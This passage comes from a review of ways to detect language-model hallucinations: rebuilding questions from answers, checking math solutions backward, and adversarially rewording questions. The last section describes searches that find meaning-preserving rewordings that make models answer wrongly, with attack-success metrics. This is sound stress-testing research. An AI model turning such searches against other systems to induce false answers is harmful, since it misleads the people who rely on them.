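| Over 1 million | 14 | 9 | 20 of 86 |
| All | 78 | 60 | 65 of 222 |

Reverse Validation did much better than asking ChatGPT whether an article contained false information, because ChatGPT called all 300 articles factual. SelfCheckGPT flagged nearly everything, partly because its threshold came from a different set of texts. Reverse Validation also needed little compute. The list version used about 500 tokens and seven seconds per article, and the question version used about 300 tokens and under three seconds. The question version caught slightly fewer errors, 57, and wrongly flagged 83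 sound articles.

The method's main weakness is false alarms. It flagged over half of the sound articles on obscure subjects. The reversal curse may explain some of these cases, because a model can state facts about a little-known person yet fail to name the person from those facts. Exact string matching caused others. For the article on Maximilian II Emanuel, ChatGPT gave "Max Emanuel, Elector of Bavaria", the same man, but the program counted a mismatch. Using a language model to judge the matches reduced false alarms, but the method then missed considerably more errors.

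False alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 40 of them are false. If the overall rates from PHD carried over, the check would catch about 31 of the 40 and wrongly flag about 281 of the 960 true answers, so only about one flag in ten would point to a real error.

The method also let through outdated articles. One said that the National Hockey League had 31 teams, which was true until another team joined in 2021. The method missed the error because ChatGPT had learned the old figure. Bang and colleagues would call this outdated knowledge rather than hallucination, but it would still misinform a user.

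Even a model with up-to-date knowledge might pass that article. A description of a professional ice hockey league with teams in the United States and Canada identifies the NHL whether it lists 31 teams or 32. Yehuda and colleagues found the same problem with film casts. If a model listed the whole cast correctly but added one actor who was not in the film, the reconstruction still led to the right film.

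Checking each claim separately reduces this problem. In *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2024) break a text into triples such as (Einstein, receive, Nobel Prize) and have the model reconstruct each part. However, a text can be false even when each separate claim is true. They give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for proposing the theory of relativity." Einstein proposed the theory and won the prize, but he won it for other work. The researchers therefore also connect the triples in a graph so that the program can account for links between facts, and they report better detection than with earlier methods.

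### Tests on newer models

InterrogateLLM performed reasonably well in one recent comparison and badly in two others. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested it on eight open-weight (freely downloadable) models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.5. They used seven sets of tasks, ranging from trivia to programming. InterrogateLLM's average AUC was between 0.71 and 0.74, depending on the model.

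That made it the best of the methods that need no training, though its lead over semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning, was at most about two points. Deng and colleagues' new detector reached between 0.79 and 0.83 on the Llama and Qwen models. However, it has to learn from labelled answers and needs access to a model's internal activity, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

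Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2026) obtained much lower figures in *AURORA*. InterrogateLLM's average balanced accuracy ranged from 59% to 67% across four open-weight models. On one set of trivia questions, it ranged from 57% for Llama 3 8B to 84% for Ministral 3 8B. On HaluEval, a benchmark of true and hallucinated answers, it was between 50% and 51% for three of the models and 57% for the fourth.

Deng and colleagues also used HaluEval, and their AUC on it was at least 0.70 for every model. The difference may be due to who wrote the answers. HaluEval comes with false answers from a model that was instructed to hallucinate, and an answer written to look right for a particular question will tend to lead back to that question. Deng and colleagues had each model write its own answers, which is closer to how a user would apply the check. If this explanation is right, reconstruction is better at detecting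 a model's spontaneous errors than at detecting false answers deliberately written to look right.

Questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* were also difficult for InterrogateLLM. *HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score of 0.43 for InterrogateLLM and 0.65 for SelfCheckGPT. The F1 score combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations with the share of hallucinations that the method flags, and a perfect score is 1. InterrogateLLM's low score is unsurprising, because the answer to a *Jeopardy!* clue is usually a single name that could answer many other clues.

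Neither of the 2026 comparisons includes a leading commercial model. Stronger models would probably write better reconstructions, but they might also be better at recovering the question from a false answer, so it is unclear whether the check would improve.

Other researchers use reconstruction to improve answers instead of flagging them. In *CCQA* (2025), small models attempt a reasoning problem several times. If no answer has a clear majority, the program rebuilds a question from each solution and keeps the solution whose question is closest to the original. *ReLoop* (2025) uses question reconstruction as one of the signals for training models that answer questions about images.

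### Why a recoverable answer can be false

Reconstruction measures whether an answer leads the model back to the question. Truth is a different property, and all four combinations occur.

| | The model recovers the question | The model does not recover the question |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | "Paris", for the capital of France | "1969", for the year of the first Moon landing |
| False answer | "Humans use only 10% of their brains", for how much of their brains people use | The cast of *Mrs. Doubtfire*, for the cast of *Jumanji* |

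The check gives the right verdict on Paris and on the wrong cast. It fails on the other two answers.

"1969" is the correct year for the Moon landing, but it also answers many other questions, such as when the Woodstock festival took place. A model that receives only the number cannot tell which question the user asked. Yehuda and colleagues list this ambiguity among the limitations of their method. The reversed examples help a little, since the model is more likely to reconstruct a question about the Moon if all of them concern space flight.

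A bare answer tends to fail this test even when it is true. An obvious remedy is to have the model answer in a full sentence, such as "People first landed on the Moon in 1969," but that sentence contains the question, so it tends to pass even when it is false. With the year changed to 1959, it would lead back to the question just as easily, like the false sentence about Oasis and the Haçienda.

The check therefore works best if the answer is specific enough to identify the question but does not repeat it. A capital city normally belongs to one country, and a long list of actors normally belongs to one film. An author and a year are less specific, because some authors publish several books in a year. In tests by Yehuda and colleagues where a model checked its own answers, balanced accuracy was 96–99% for capitals, 74–75% for films and 67–71% for books. The tasks differ in other ways too, but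 a tester can reasonably expect the check to be less reliable when the answer is only a date, a number or a common name.

Chatbots often restate the question at the start of a response. Anyone using this check should remove the restatement first, or nearly every response will pass.

Reconstructing the question from the answer can miss common myths, such as the belief that humans use only 10% of their brains. A model that has learned the myth from many texts will link the question to the claim and the claim back to the question. Even a model that would reject the myth can recover the question, because the reconstruction does not depend on whether the answer is true. Using a second model to reconstruct the question gives little protection if it learned from similar texts.

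Popular falsehoods seem to weaken InterrogateLLM less than this argument might suggest. One of the sets that Deng and colleagues used is TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. InterrogateLLM's AUC there was between 0.68 and 0.73. For seven of the eight models, this was below the average across all tasks, but at most by slightly more than two points. Perhaps many of the wrong answers were ordinary errors rather than popular myths. The check is still of some use on such questions, although an answer is not safe to trust just because the model can recover its question.

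Leaks also cause false passes. In Reverse Validation, the question must not contain the hidden subject's name, or the model can copy it. A program can search for the full name, but it may miss nicknames, abbreviations and parts of names. For example, one PHD article is about the "History of Jordan", and its claims would be difficult to list without the word "Jordan".

### When the model writes a bad question

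A mismatch can also arise because the model is bad at writing questions. Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied this skill on its own in *Reverse Question Answering*. They gave 16 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, an answer and asked for a question that only that answer would fit. Any valid question counted. They also had the same models answer ordinary questions, to compare the two directions.

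The researchers collected 3,443 pairs of questions and answers. About half the answers were numerical, either plain numbers such as 104 or numbers with a unit or label such as "523 AD". The rest were text, ranging from well-known names such as Vincent van Gogh to obscure paintings. GPT-4o judged whether each question was valid and agreed with human annotators 90% of the time.

In 31 of 32 comparisons with textual answers, the models were slightly better at writing questions than at answering them. With numerical answers, they were much worse at writing questions, and for plain numbers the gap exceeded 80 percentage points for Llama 3 and Cohere's Command-R. Given the answer 488, GPT-4 proposed "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?", but that sum is 77.

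Balepur and colleagues then asked the models their own questions, without showing them the original answers. GPT-4 answered 77 of its questions correctly. Claude 3 Opus, given the answer "127 countries", had asked how many members of the United Nations have no veto in the Security Council. When asked this question, it correctly answered 188. In 33% of cases, Opus wrote a faulty question and then answered it correctly, so it had the knowledge to see that the question was wrong but did not use it while writing.

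Many faulty questions about plain numbers involved several steps, such as adding up primes or counting the legs of several animals. Valid ones more often required a single calculation or a familiar fact, such as the number of days in a leap year. Some models also reused stock questions. Llama 3 70B produced 379 duplicates for the 900 plain numbers. Other questions had no definite answer, such as how many people attended an unnamed community festival the previous year.

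These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones that reason before answering would probably do better. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy at writing numerical questions by about 15 percentage points, but its accuracy at answering them was still much higher. Models could also get around the task by including the answer in the question. In an early trial, one model given "150 people" wrote a question about how many of the 150 people had attended a conference. Balepur and colleagues then prohibited this.

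A valid question may still differ from the original. For numbers with a unit or label, GPT-4's valid questions matched the originals in at most 40% of cases. One match came from the answer "120 counties", for which GPT-4 asked about Kentucky, as the original question did. For plain numbers, no valid question from any model matched the original. Because InterrogateLLM would compare all these questions with the originals, it could flag many correct answers, although its reversed examples would make some matches easier.

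Balepur and colleagues' procedure suggests a control. If a reconstruction does not match the original question, the tester can ask the model the reconstructed question in a new conversation. Suppose the original answer was "127 countries" and the model reconstructs the question about the veto. If the model then answers 188, the reconstruction was faulty, and the mismatch is not evidence against the original answer. If it answers 127 again, the model does connect that answer with a different question, and the original answer is worth checking further.

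## Reversing a worked problem to recover its conditions

*Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple example to show how backward reasoning can check a solution. Emma has two apples and Jack has three. Suppose a model answers that they have six together. If they have six and Emma has two, Jack must have four. But he has three in the original problem, so the answer is wrong.

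The check works better for arithmetic than for factual questions. A wrong total normally leads back to the wrong number of apples, while a false sentence about where Oasis first played can still lead back to the original question. The tester doesn't need an answer key, because the problem already gives the number to be recovered.

A number in a problem can be recovered from the answer only if the answer depends on it. *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Dana, who works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday for $13 an hour. The problem asks what she earned over the weekend. The answer is $169 however long she worked on Friday, so nobody can recover the 9 hours from it.

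### Hiding one number

Weng and colleagues had a model solve each problem five times and used backward reasoning to choose among its answers. The model turns each candidate answer into a statement, such as "Jackie has 18 apples more than Adam", and adds it to the problem. A program replaces the numbers in the problem with X, one at a time, and the model works out X. After ten rounds, the program picks the candidate with which the model most often recovered the original numbers. Hiding each number in turn keeps an irrelevant one from deciding the result.

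Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, simplified the procedure. They replace a number in the question with x, leave the rest unchanged, and add a fixed sentence that gives the candidate answer and asks for x. They also take into account how often the model originally gave each answer.

In one of their problems, three consecutive odd numbers add up to 69, and the task is to find the smallest. The answer is 21, but the model gave 23 in 24 of 40 attempts and 21 in only 16, so a majority vote would pick the wrong answer. The program then hid the 69. The model recovered it in all ten attempts when given 21 as the answer, but calculated 75 every time when given 23.

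The score of a candidate answer *a* is

*S*(*a*) = *F*(*a*)^*α* × *B*(*a*)^(1 − *α*)

*F*(*a*) is the share of forward attempts that gave *a*, and *B*(*a*) is the share of all successful recoveries that started from *a*. Jiang and colleagues set *α* to 0.5, which weights the two equally, and found that a wide range of other values made little difference. The score for 21 is √(0.4 × 1) = 0.63. The score for 23 is practically zero, because no attempt starting from 23 recovered 69.

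The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. All four models are now several generations old.

| Experiment | Model | One attempt | Majority vote | Vote plus backward check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | code-davinci-002 | 60.8% | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | text-davinci-003 | 55.8% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.2% | 81.9% | 85.1% |
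| Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4 | 93.4% | 94.8% | 95.4% |

For all four models, most of the gain over a single attempt came from the vote. Weng and colleagues also tested their check without a vote, and accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.1%. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues used more complex worked examples in the prompt, and text-davinci-003 did slightly worse with the check (78.7%) than with the vote alone (79.1%).

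This kind of check can only choose among answers the model has already produced. Across six problem sets, GPT-3.5 Turbo's majority vote failed 505 times, and in 211 of those cases no attempt had reached the right answer. Jiang and colleagues count 54 of the other 294 failures as repaired. That is a net figure because failures on one set rose from 14 to 15, which means the check must also have overturned at least one right answer.

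The model recovered the hidden number about twice as often from a right answer as from a wrong one. Wrong answers still passed quite often, so one successful recovery is weak evidence that an answer is right. The method is safer for ranking several answers than for approving a single one. It also takes many calls to the model. With two candidate answers, three numbers to hide and the eight attempts per number that Jiang and colleagues used, one problem needs 48 backward attempts.

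Models from around 2023 were bad at recovering a number hidden from a problem, even when given the right answer. Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023) found in *Fill in the Blank* that GPT-4 solved 92.8% of GSM8K problems in the normal direction but filled in the missing number only 38.6% of the time.

Much of this gap may have come from the awkward format, in which the model saw a question with a number blanked out, followed by the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo recovered 10.8% of the hidden numbers this way. When it first rewrote the problem as a statement containing x and a question asking for x, it recovered 36.1%. On MultiArith, a set of easier problems, the same change raised its accuracy from 14.5% to 71.7%. A tester who only blanks out a number may be measuring the model's confusion about the task.

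### Rebuilding the whole problem

Instead of hiding a number, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *RCoT*, have the model rebuild the entire problem from its solution. In one of their examples, Lana has 72 nickels and puts them into stacks of 8, and the question is how many stacks she can make. ChatGPT divided 72 by 5, perhaps because a nickel is worth five cents, and answered 14. The check has five steps:

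1. The model reads only the solution and writes the problem that it seems to answer. Here, Lana has 72 nickels and wants piles of 5.
2. The model lists the conditions of the original problem and of the rebuilt one.
3. It decides, one condition at a time, whether each follows from the other list. "8 in each stack" does not follow from the rebuilt problem, so the solution overlooked it. "Piles of 5" does not follow from the original, so the model invented it.
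4. It compares the two questions, in case it solved a different problem from the one it was given.
5. It receives a list of the discrepancies and revises its solution. ChatGPT then divided 72 by 8 and got 9.

An invented condition such as the piles of 5 is an intrinsic hallucination, because the problem's text doesn't support it. Xue and colleagues sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong solutions by hand to measure how common such errors were and how many RCoT detected.

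| Error | Solutions | Found by RCoT |
|---|---|---|
| Invented condition | 31 | 16 |
| Overlooked condition | 6 | 5 |
| Misread question | 8 | 5 |
| Other, such as a slip in calculation or logic | 55 | 0 |

RCoT found none of the other errors because it doesn't check the calculation. A solution with the mistake 2 + 3 = 6 still uses both of the original numbers, so RCoT reconstructs the correct problem from it. Hiding one of the numbers would probably catch that mistake.

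RCoT can also catch errors that hiding a number might miss. In another example, 90 people split into groups of nine, and the members of three-fifths of the groups bring back two seashells each. ChatGPT counted two shells per group and answered 12 instead of 108. RCoT detected the changed condition. Hiding the number of shells might not have worked, because a model that repeated the misreading would divide 12 shells by six groups and recover the original two.

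Comparing the conditions one by one was essential. When Xue and colleagues had ChatGPT compare the two problems as a whole, its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 74.2%, below the 79.0% it reached without any check. The full procedure raised accuracy to 82.0%.

A vague instruction to check the work could make a model less accurate. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, telling ChatGPT to double-check its answers cut its accuracy from 51.3% to 42.7%, because it changed right answers to wrong ones. RCoT instead raised accuracy to 55.5%. When the researchers wrote the feedback themselves, ChatGPT reached 94.6% on GSM8K. Evidently, finding its errors was harder for ChatGPT than correcting them once someone had identified them.

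*Exploring Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2025) compares recovering one hidden item with recovering the whole question, using eight models from 2023. In one problem, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip and stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The answer is the 25 miles he travels between the stops. In the "hiding" version, the model must recover the 20 miles. In the "blanking" version, it receives the background and the answer and must write the question.

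Models did much better at writing the question when they received a worked answer instead of a bare one. On medical exam questions, GPT-4's score rose from 62.8 to 90.2 and Llama-2 70B's from 24.2 to 47.8. Ranaldi and Pucci acknowledge that a worked answer often restates parts of the question, which is the same problem that affects the reconstruction of factual questions.

These scores measure how similar the rebuilt question is to the original, and a tester can't compare them directly with GPT-4's 75.3% accuracy at recovering hidden items on the same exam. Similarity scores can miss differences in meaning, but when Ranaldi and Pucci repeated one of their experiments with GPT-4 as the judge, they got similar results.

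### Building a test from reversed problems

These methods all check or improve individual answers. *REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead evaluates models by turning existing benchmark problems into new ones with known answers. In the apple problem, a program would hide the number of apples Jack has (three), state that the total is five, and ask for the hidden number. At this stage, the text still contains both the original question and the new one.

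Google's Gemini 3 Flash then rewrites the text as a normal problem: "Emma and Jack have five apples together. If Emma has two, how many does Jack have?" In a separate prompt, Gemini tries to solve the new problem, and must reject it if it gives away its answer or has more than one. A program accepts the problem only if Gemini's solution matches the hidden number. Otherwise the process starts again, if necessary with another number.

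The check for leaks is needed because the rest of a problem can reveal a number even when the figure is hidden. One competition problem asks how many ways seven people can sit at a round table if none of "the 3 people Pierre, Rosa, and Thomas" sit together. If the 3 is hidden, a reader can still find it by counting the names.

Zhao and colleagues obtained accepted reversals for 1,528 of 1,540 problems from six benchmarks. The benchmarks were GSM8K; MGSM, which has similar problems in 11 languages; MATH-500, which has competition problems; AgentCoMa, which mixes arithmetic with common sense; and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a difficult American school competition. They tested 20 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every problem ten times, and its score is the average share of correct answers.

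The table gives the scores of six of the models on the original and the reversed problems, in per cent.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Nemotron-32B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma3-12B | Llama3.1-70B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.6 → 96.5 | 93.2 → 89.0 | 84.1 → 84.7 | 93.5 → 93.8 | 86.5 → 81.8 | 57.4 → 42.9 |
| MGSM | 84.2 → 87.4 | 73.1 → 73.8 | 84.2 → 87.0 | 85.3 → 88.5 | 60.9 → 57.9 | 32.0 → 24.7 |
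| MATH-500 | 69.0 → 74.2 | 54.4 → 47.8 | 62.2 → 64.5 | 74.2 → 71.4 | 50.4 → 54.1 | 29.3 → 29.9 |
| AgentCoMa | 75.0 → 60.5 | 71.3 → 43.8 | 74.9 → 61.9 | 49.9 → 53.3 | 46.8 → 42.5 | 32.4 → 24.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.8 → 37.5 | 32.5 → 21.1 | 40.0 → 31.8 | 20.7 → 33.2 | 8.2 → 4.3 | 0.4 → 4.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 41.8 → 28.9 | 20.0 → 13.6 | 32.1 → 22.9 | 14.3 → 46.4 | 1.1 → 23.2 | 0.4 → 7.5 |

On GSM8K, the best of these models do about equally well forward and backward, whereas GPT-4 scored more than 50 points lower backward in 2023. Better models are surely part of the reason, but so is the natural wording of the new problems. Weaker models such as Mixtral still do much worse backward.

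The AIME results are mixed. DeepSeek-R1-32B fell from 56.8% to 37.5% on the 2024 problems, while Gemma3-12B rose from 14.3% to 46.4% on the 2025 ones. Each AIME set has only 28 problems, so one problem is worth 3.6 points, and Gemma's rise equals nine problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the small sets and low starting scores explain part of such gains.

On AIME 2024, all nine DeepSeek-R1, Nemotron and Qwen3 models, which were trained in long reasoning, did worse on the reversed problems. On AIME 2025, all 11 other models did better. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this pattern. Guessing may account for some of the gains, because a number hidden in the text is often small, while the answer to an AIME problem can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Mistral-7B solved none of the original 2025 problems but got 7.9% on the reversed ones.

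The losses may be partly due to the response limit of 8,192 tokens for AIME and 4,096 for the other benchmarks. Models that reason at length can reach the limit before they answer. Qwen3-32B scored lower than the much smaller Qwen3-4B on the original GSM8K problems (84.1% against 92.0%), which would make sense if the limit had cut off some of its responses. If reversed problems take more steps, the limit would hurt these models more on those problems. Anyone repeating the test should count unfinished responses separately.

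### From right to wrong and from wrong to right

An unchanged average can hide many changes on individual problems. Zhao and colleagues therefore classify each pair of problems by whether most of a model's ten answers were right.

| Original problem | Reversed problem | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model can work in both directions |
| Right | Wrong | The reversed problem is harder or ambiguous, or the model relied on a familiar form |
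| Wrong | Right | The reversed problem is easier, or its answer is easier to guess |
| Wrong | Wrong | Both problems are too hard for the model |

In this analysis, the models' average accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed, going from 51.7% to 53.9%. But 13.5% of cases went from right to wrong, roughly a quarter of those the models had originally solved. At least as many must have gone from wrong to right, since the average didn't fall.

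Some of these changes are probably due to chance, as with WikiProfile, but Zhao and colleagues report no re-ask control, so how many is unknown.

They looked for two other causes of right-to-wrong changes. One was difficulty, which they measured by how often all the models failed on the reversed problems involved. The other was "answer anchoring", in which a model gives the answer to the original problem even though the new one asks for something else.

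| Benchmark | Right to wrong, of all cases | Average failure rate on these reversed problems | Old answer repeated, of right-to-wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.3% | 79% | 0.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.8% | 80% | 1.1% |
| MATH-500 | 13.5% | 72% | 1.5% |
| MGSM, English | 14.1% | 44% | 1.7% |
| MGSM, Swahili | 11.5% | 38% | 3.7% |

(AgentCoMa is missing because the paper gives two incompatible sets of accuracy figures for it.)

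On AIME and MATH-500, the models' failures were mostly on reversed problems that were hard for all of them. Difficulty explains less on MGSM, where models solved the problems that produced failures more often than not. Zhao and colleagues attribute many of these failures to models reverting to the original problem's answer. Their figures give little support for that, since even in Swahili more than 96% of the failures ended in a different wrong answer.

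Anchoring does happen. In one case, the correct answer was 20 for the original problem and −1 for the reversed one. The model calculated 100 − 101 = −1, rejected this result because a number of feet can't be negative, and then wrote that 100 − |−1| = 20. The last equation is false, and the 20 probably came from the original answer.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised the original problem, and they note that anchoring was rarer on newer benchmarks. Models repeated the old answer in 2.9% of all responses to reversed MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for AIME 2025. However, a reversed problem includes the old answer as one of its conditions, so a model can copy it from the prompt even if the original was not in its training data.

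The GSM8K figures are also evidence against memorisation as the main cause. Models gave the old answer in 1.4% of responses to the rewritten reversals, slightly less than the 1.8% for GSM-Symbolic, which changes names and numbers but keeps the direction of the problem. The rate was 5.7% for reversals that skipped the rewriting step, but those still contained the original question, and some models may have answered that question instead.

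Models from the same family tended to fail on the same reversed problems. The overlap between two models is the number of problems on which both went from right to wrong, divided by the number on which at least one did. On MATH-500, this overlap averaged 0.38 within families and 0.18 across families. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that shared training data or methods contribute to the failures.

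Some overlap would occur anyway, because a model can go from right to wrong only on problems it originally solved, and related models tend to solve the same ones. On GSM8K, where most models solve most of the problems, the difference was small (0.14 against 0.10) and not statistically significant. The researchers call their evidence for memorisation suggestive rather than conclusive, since they couldn't inspect the training data.

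### Training on reversed problems

If models do badly in reverse partly because they have seldom practised it, training should help. In Chen and colleagues' method, RevThink, a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solves a problem, writes a reversed version and solves that too. They kept only examples where the forward solution was correct and the reversed solution was consistent with the original problem. They then trained two smaller models to solve the original problem, write the reversed question and solve it. After training, the models only solved questions forward, so they needed no extra computation.

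Average accuracy across eight tests of mathematics, logic and common sense rose by 13.5 points and was 6.8 points higher than with training on the stronger model's forward solutions alone. The benefit was smaller in mathematics. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B, one of the two models, went from 54.7% to 60.9% with reversed questions, compared with 59.1% with additional forward solutions. On questions about dates, it reached 70.4% with reversed questions and 49.1% with additional forward solutions.

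Zhang and Xiong's *BackMATH* provides a larger set of such problems, about 14,000, each made by swapping the result with one of the conditions.

Zhao and colleagues tested their reversed problems as training data for four small models. They trained one version of each model on 1,000 GSM8K problems and their reversals, and another on the same 1,000 problems twice. The version trained with reversals scored higher in 18 of 24 comparisons on ordinary benchmarks (17 according to the paper's text). Most gains were small, such as 48.5% versus 46.2% for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500. On GSM8K itself, three of the four models scored slightly higher with the repeated problems.

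For each benchmark, the researchers also chose the training stage that scored best on it. Both versions had this advantage, but it makes small differences less reliable. Both this experiment and Chen and colleagues' measured accuracy on ordinary questions, so neither shows that the models became better at reversed problems or invented less.

### What a wrong answer to a reversed problem means

A reversed problem may have more than one answer, just as a reversed factual question may. "What is the remainder when 17 is divided by 5?" has the answer 2, but "Which number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5?" has infinitely many answers. ReverseMath relies on Gemini to detect such problems. If Gemini gives only the hidden number, the faulty problem passes the check, and a model that finds another valid answer is marked wrong.

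Gemini also limits how hard the test can be, because the program discards any valid problem that Gemini can't solve. The program dropped only 12 of the 1,540 problems altogether, but that understates the effect, because it can hide a different number after a failed attempt and so tends to end up with numbers that Gemini can recover. Challenging a model stronger than Gemini 3 Flash would require a stronger verifier or human reviewers.

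Lower accuracy on reversed problems can come from arithmetic errors as well as invented conditions, so it doesn't by itself show that a model is inventing more facts. The two kinds of error need different remedies. A calculator can prevent a mistake in division, but it can't stop a model from dividing by 5 when the number in the problem is 8.

To separate the two, the tester has to read the solutions or have a judge model compare the conditions they use with those in the problem, as RCoT does. The prompt should also allow the answer that a problem has no unique solution. In Xue and colleagues' sample, 31 of 100 wrong solutions contained an invented condition. If the same proportion held for a model that got 20% of reversed problems wrong, about 6% of all its solutions would contain one.

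## Rewording a question without changing its meaning

A model may fail a reversed problem because it is harder than the original. Difficulty is a much less likely explanation when a model fails a reworded question, because the rewording asks for the same thing. If the model answers the original correctly and the rewording wrongly, it has failed because of a change that shouldn't affect its answer.

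Sharma and colleagues looked for such failures in questions about supplied texts. One text describes the Speicher Allgemeine, a former granary in Duisburg. When asked for the building's original purpose, Google's small model Gemma 3 1B correctly answered that it was a granary. When asked for the "initial intent behind the creation" of the building, the model answered that it was to transform the technology of concrete silos. The text mentions that the building changed this technology, but not that anyone built it for that reason.

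A tester can try a handful of ordinary rewordings and see how often the model's answer changes. An adversarial tester searches for a rewording that leaves the correct answer unchanged but makes the model give a wrong one.

### When two questions mean the same

Sharma and colleagues treat a rewording *q*′ as equivalent to the original question *q* if each entails the other:

Eq(*q*, *q*′) = 1 if *q* ⇒ *q*′ and *q*′ ⇒ *q*, and 0 otherwise

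One question entails another if a full answer to the first always answers the second. "On what date did Oasis play its first concert?" entails "In which year did Oasis play its first concert?" The reverse doesn't hold, because the year alone doesn't give the date. A tester who swapped one for the other would make the question easier or harder.

Rewording a question can change its meaning even if the correct answer stays the same. Adding "Manchester" to "Which club hosted the first Oasis concert?" doesn't change the answer, but it gives the model a clue. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks five conditions. The two questions must entail each other, and the rewording must add nothing beyond the original question and its answer options, leave out nothing essential, preserve the meaning and have the same correct answer. These conditions overlap, but they give a judge model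 specific faults to look for.

A similarity score is a poor way to check that a reworded question keeps its meaning. Liang and colleagues give the example "What is the value of *p* in 24 = 2*p*?" Changing 2*p* to 3*p* barely alters the text but changes the answer, while "If doubling the value of *p* results in 24, what is *p*?" looks quite different but is equivalent to the original. Sharma and colleagues tried similarity as a low-compute first filter for one of their search methods. With thresholds between 0.75 and 0.95, the entailment check later rejected about 85% or more of the rewordings that had seemed to succeed.

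### Searching for a wording that fails

A typical search uses three language models besides the one being tested. One proposes rewordings, a second rejects those that change the meaning, and a third grades the tested model's answers. The search keeps the rewordings that bring the tested model closest to failing and starts the next round from them.

Three measures summarise the results. For question *i*, let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the model answers the original correctly, *e*ᵢⱼ be 1 if rewording *j* is equivalent to it, and *w*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the model answers that rewording wrongly. Otherwise each is 0. Sharma and colleagues report the attack success rate (ASR) for the one rewording per question that their search selects, so *j* drops out:

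ASR = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*e*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / Σᵢ *c*ᵢ

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, use the error rate for a single rewording (ER@1) and the worst-case error rate for five (WER@5):

ER@1 = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ*e*ᵢ₁*w*ᵢ₁ / Σᵢ *c*ᵢ

WER@5 = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ maxⱼ(*e*ᵢⱼ*w*ᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ *c*ᵢ, with *j* from 1 to 5

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If it fails on the first rewording of 6 of those 60, ER@1 is 10%. If it fails on at least one of five rewordings for 15 of them, WER@5 is 25%. None of these measures is a hallucination rate for the whole test, because they exclude the 40 questions the model originally got wrong. They also don't count cases where the model gets a question wrong at first and right after rewording.

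Liang and colleagues applied their search to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. They kept 347 questions for which every tested model had ranked the correct option highest. For each question, they chose the most likely wrong option and searched for an equivalent rewording that raised the model's probability of picking it. An attempt succeeded only if the model chose a wrong option and then gave an explanation that was false or misrepresented the question.

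They sampled answers with some randomness and counted a question as failed if at least one of *K* attempts produced a wrong answer. They did the same with the unchanged questions, which controls for the effect of asking repeatedly. The table shows their published rates, averaged across 16 subjects.

| Model | Original, 1 attempt | Searched rewording, 1 attempt | Original, 30 attempts | Searched rewording, 30 attempts |
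|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4% | 23% | 47% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 29% | 56% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 13% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 18% | 1% | 28% |

More than half of the 81% for the smallest model would have appeared without any rewording. The single-attempt columns are closer to what a user would experience, and they still show a clear effect, even for GPT-4o mini, which almost never failed on the original questions.

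Successful rewordings tended to be longer and use more varied vocabulary than the originals. Liang and colleagues suggest that this obscures the question. They tested only models that answer without reasoning first, and the multiple-choice format gave those models no way to abstain.

### A model trained to write difficult rewordings

Yu and colleagues trained a small language model to write the rewordings. They started with about 7,000 short factual questions from the SimpleQuestions dataset that the model Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly. During training, a rewording received no reward if it changed the question's meaning, and a higher reward if it differed from other rewordings of the same question. In a second stage, it also had to make Qwen2.5-3B answer wrongly.

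They then tested eight models on other questions. The table gives results for five of them on SimpleQuestions, with rewriters of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

| Model | Originally correct | ER@1, smaller rewriter | WER@5, smaller rewriter | ER@1, larger rewriter | WER@5, larger rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.3% | 30.4% | 71.4% | 40.1% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.1% | 23.7% | 56.8% | 34.8% | 71.1% |
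| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.4% | 32.9% | 46.4% | 39.8% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.0% | 24.1% | 37.5% | 38.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 9.8% | 25.3% | 9.9% | 26.0% |

GPT-5 was much more consistent than the other models. The larger rewriter caused far more failures in the others but made almost no difference to GPT-5. Even so, GPT-5 failed on at least one of five rewordings for a quarter of the facts it had answered correctly. This estimate is based on 5,437 questions, so sampling error is small.

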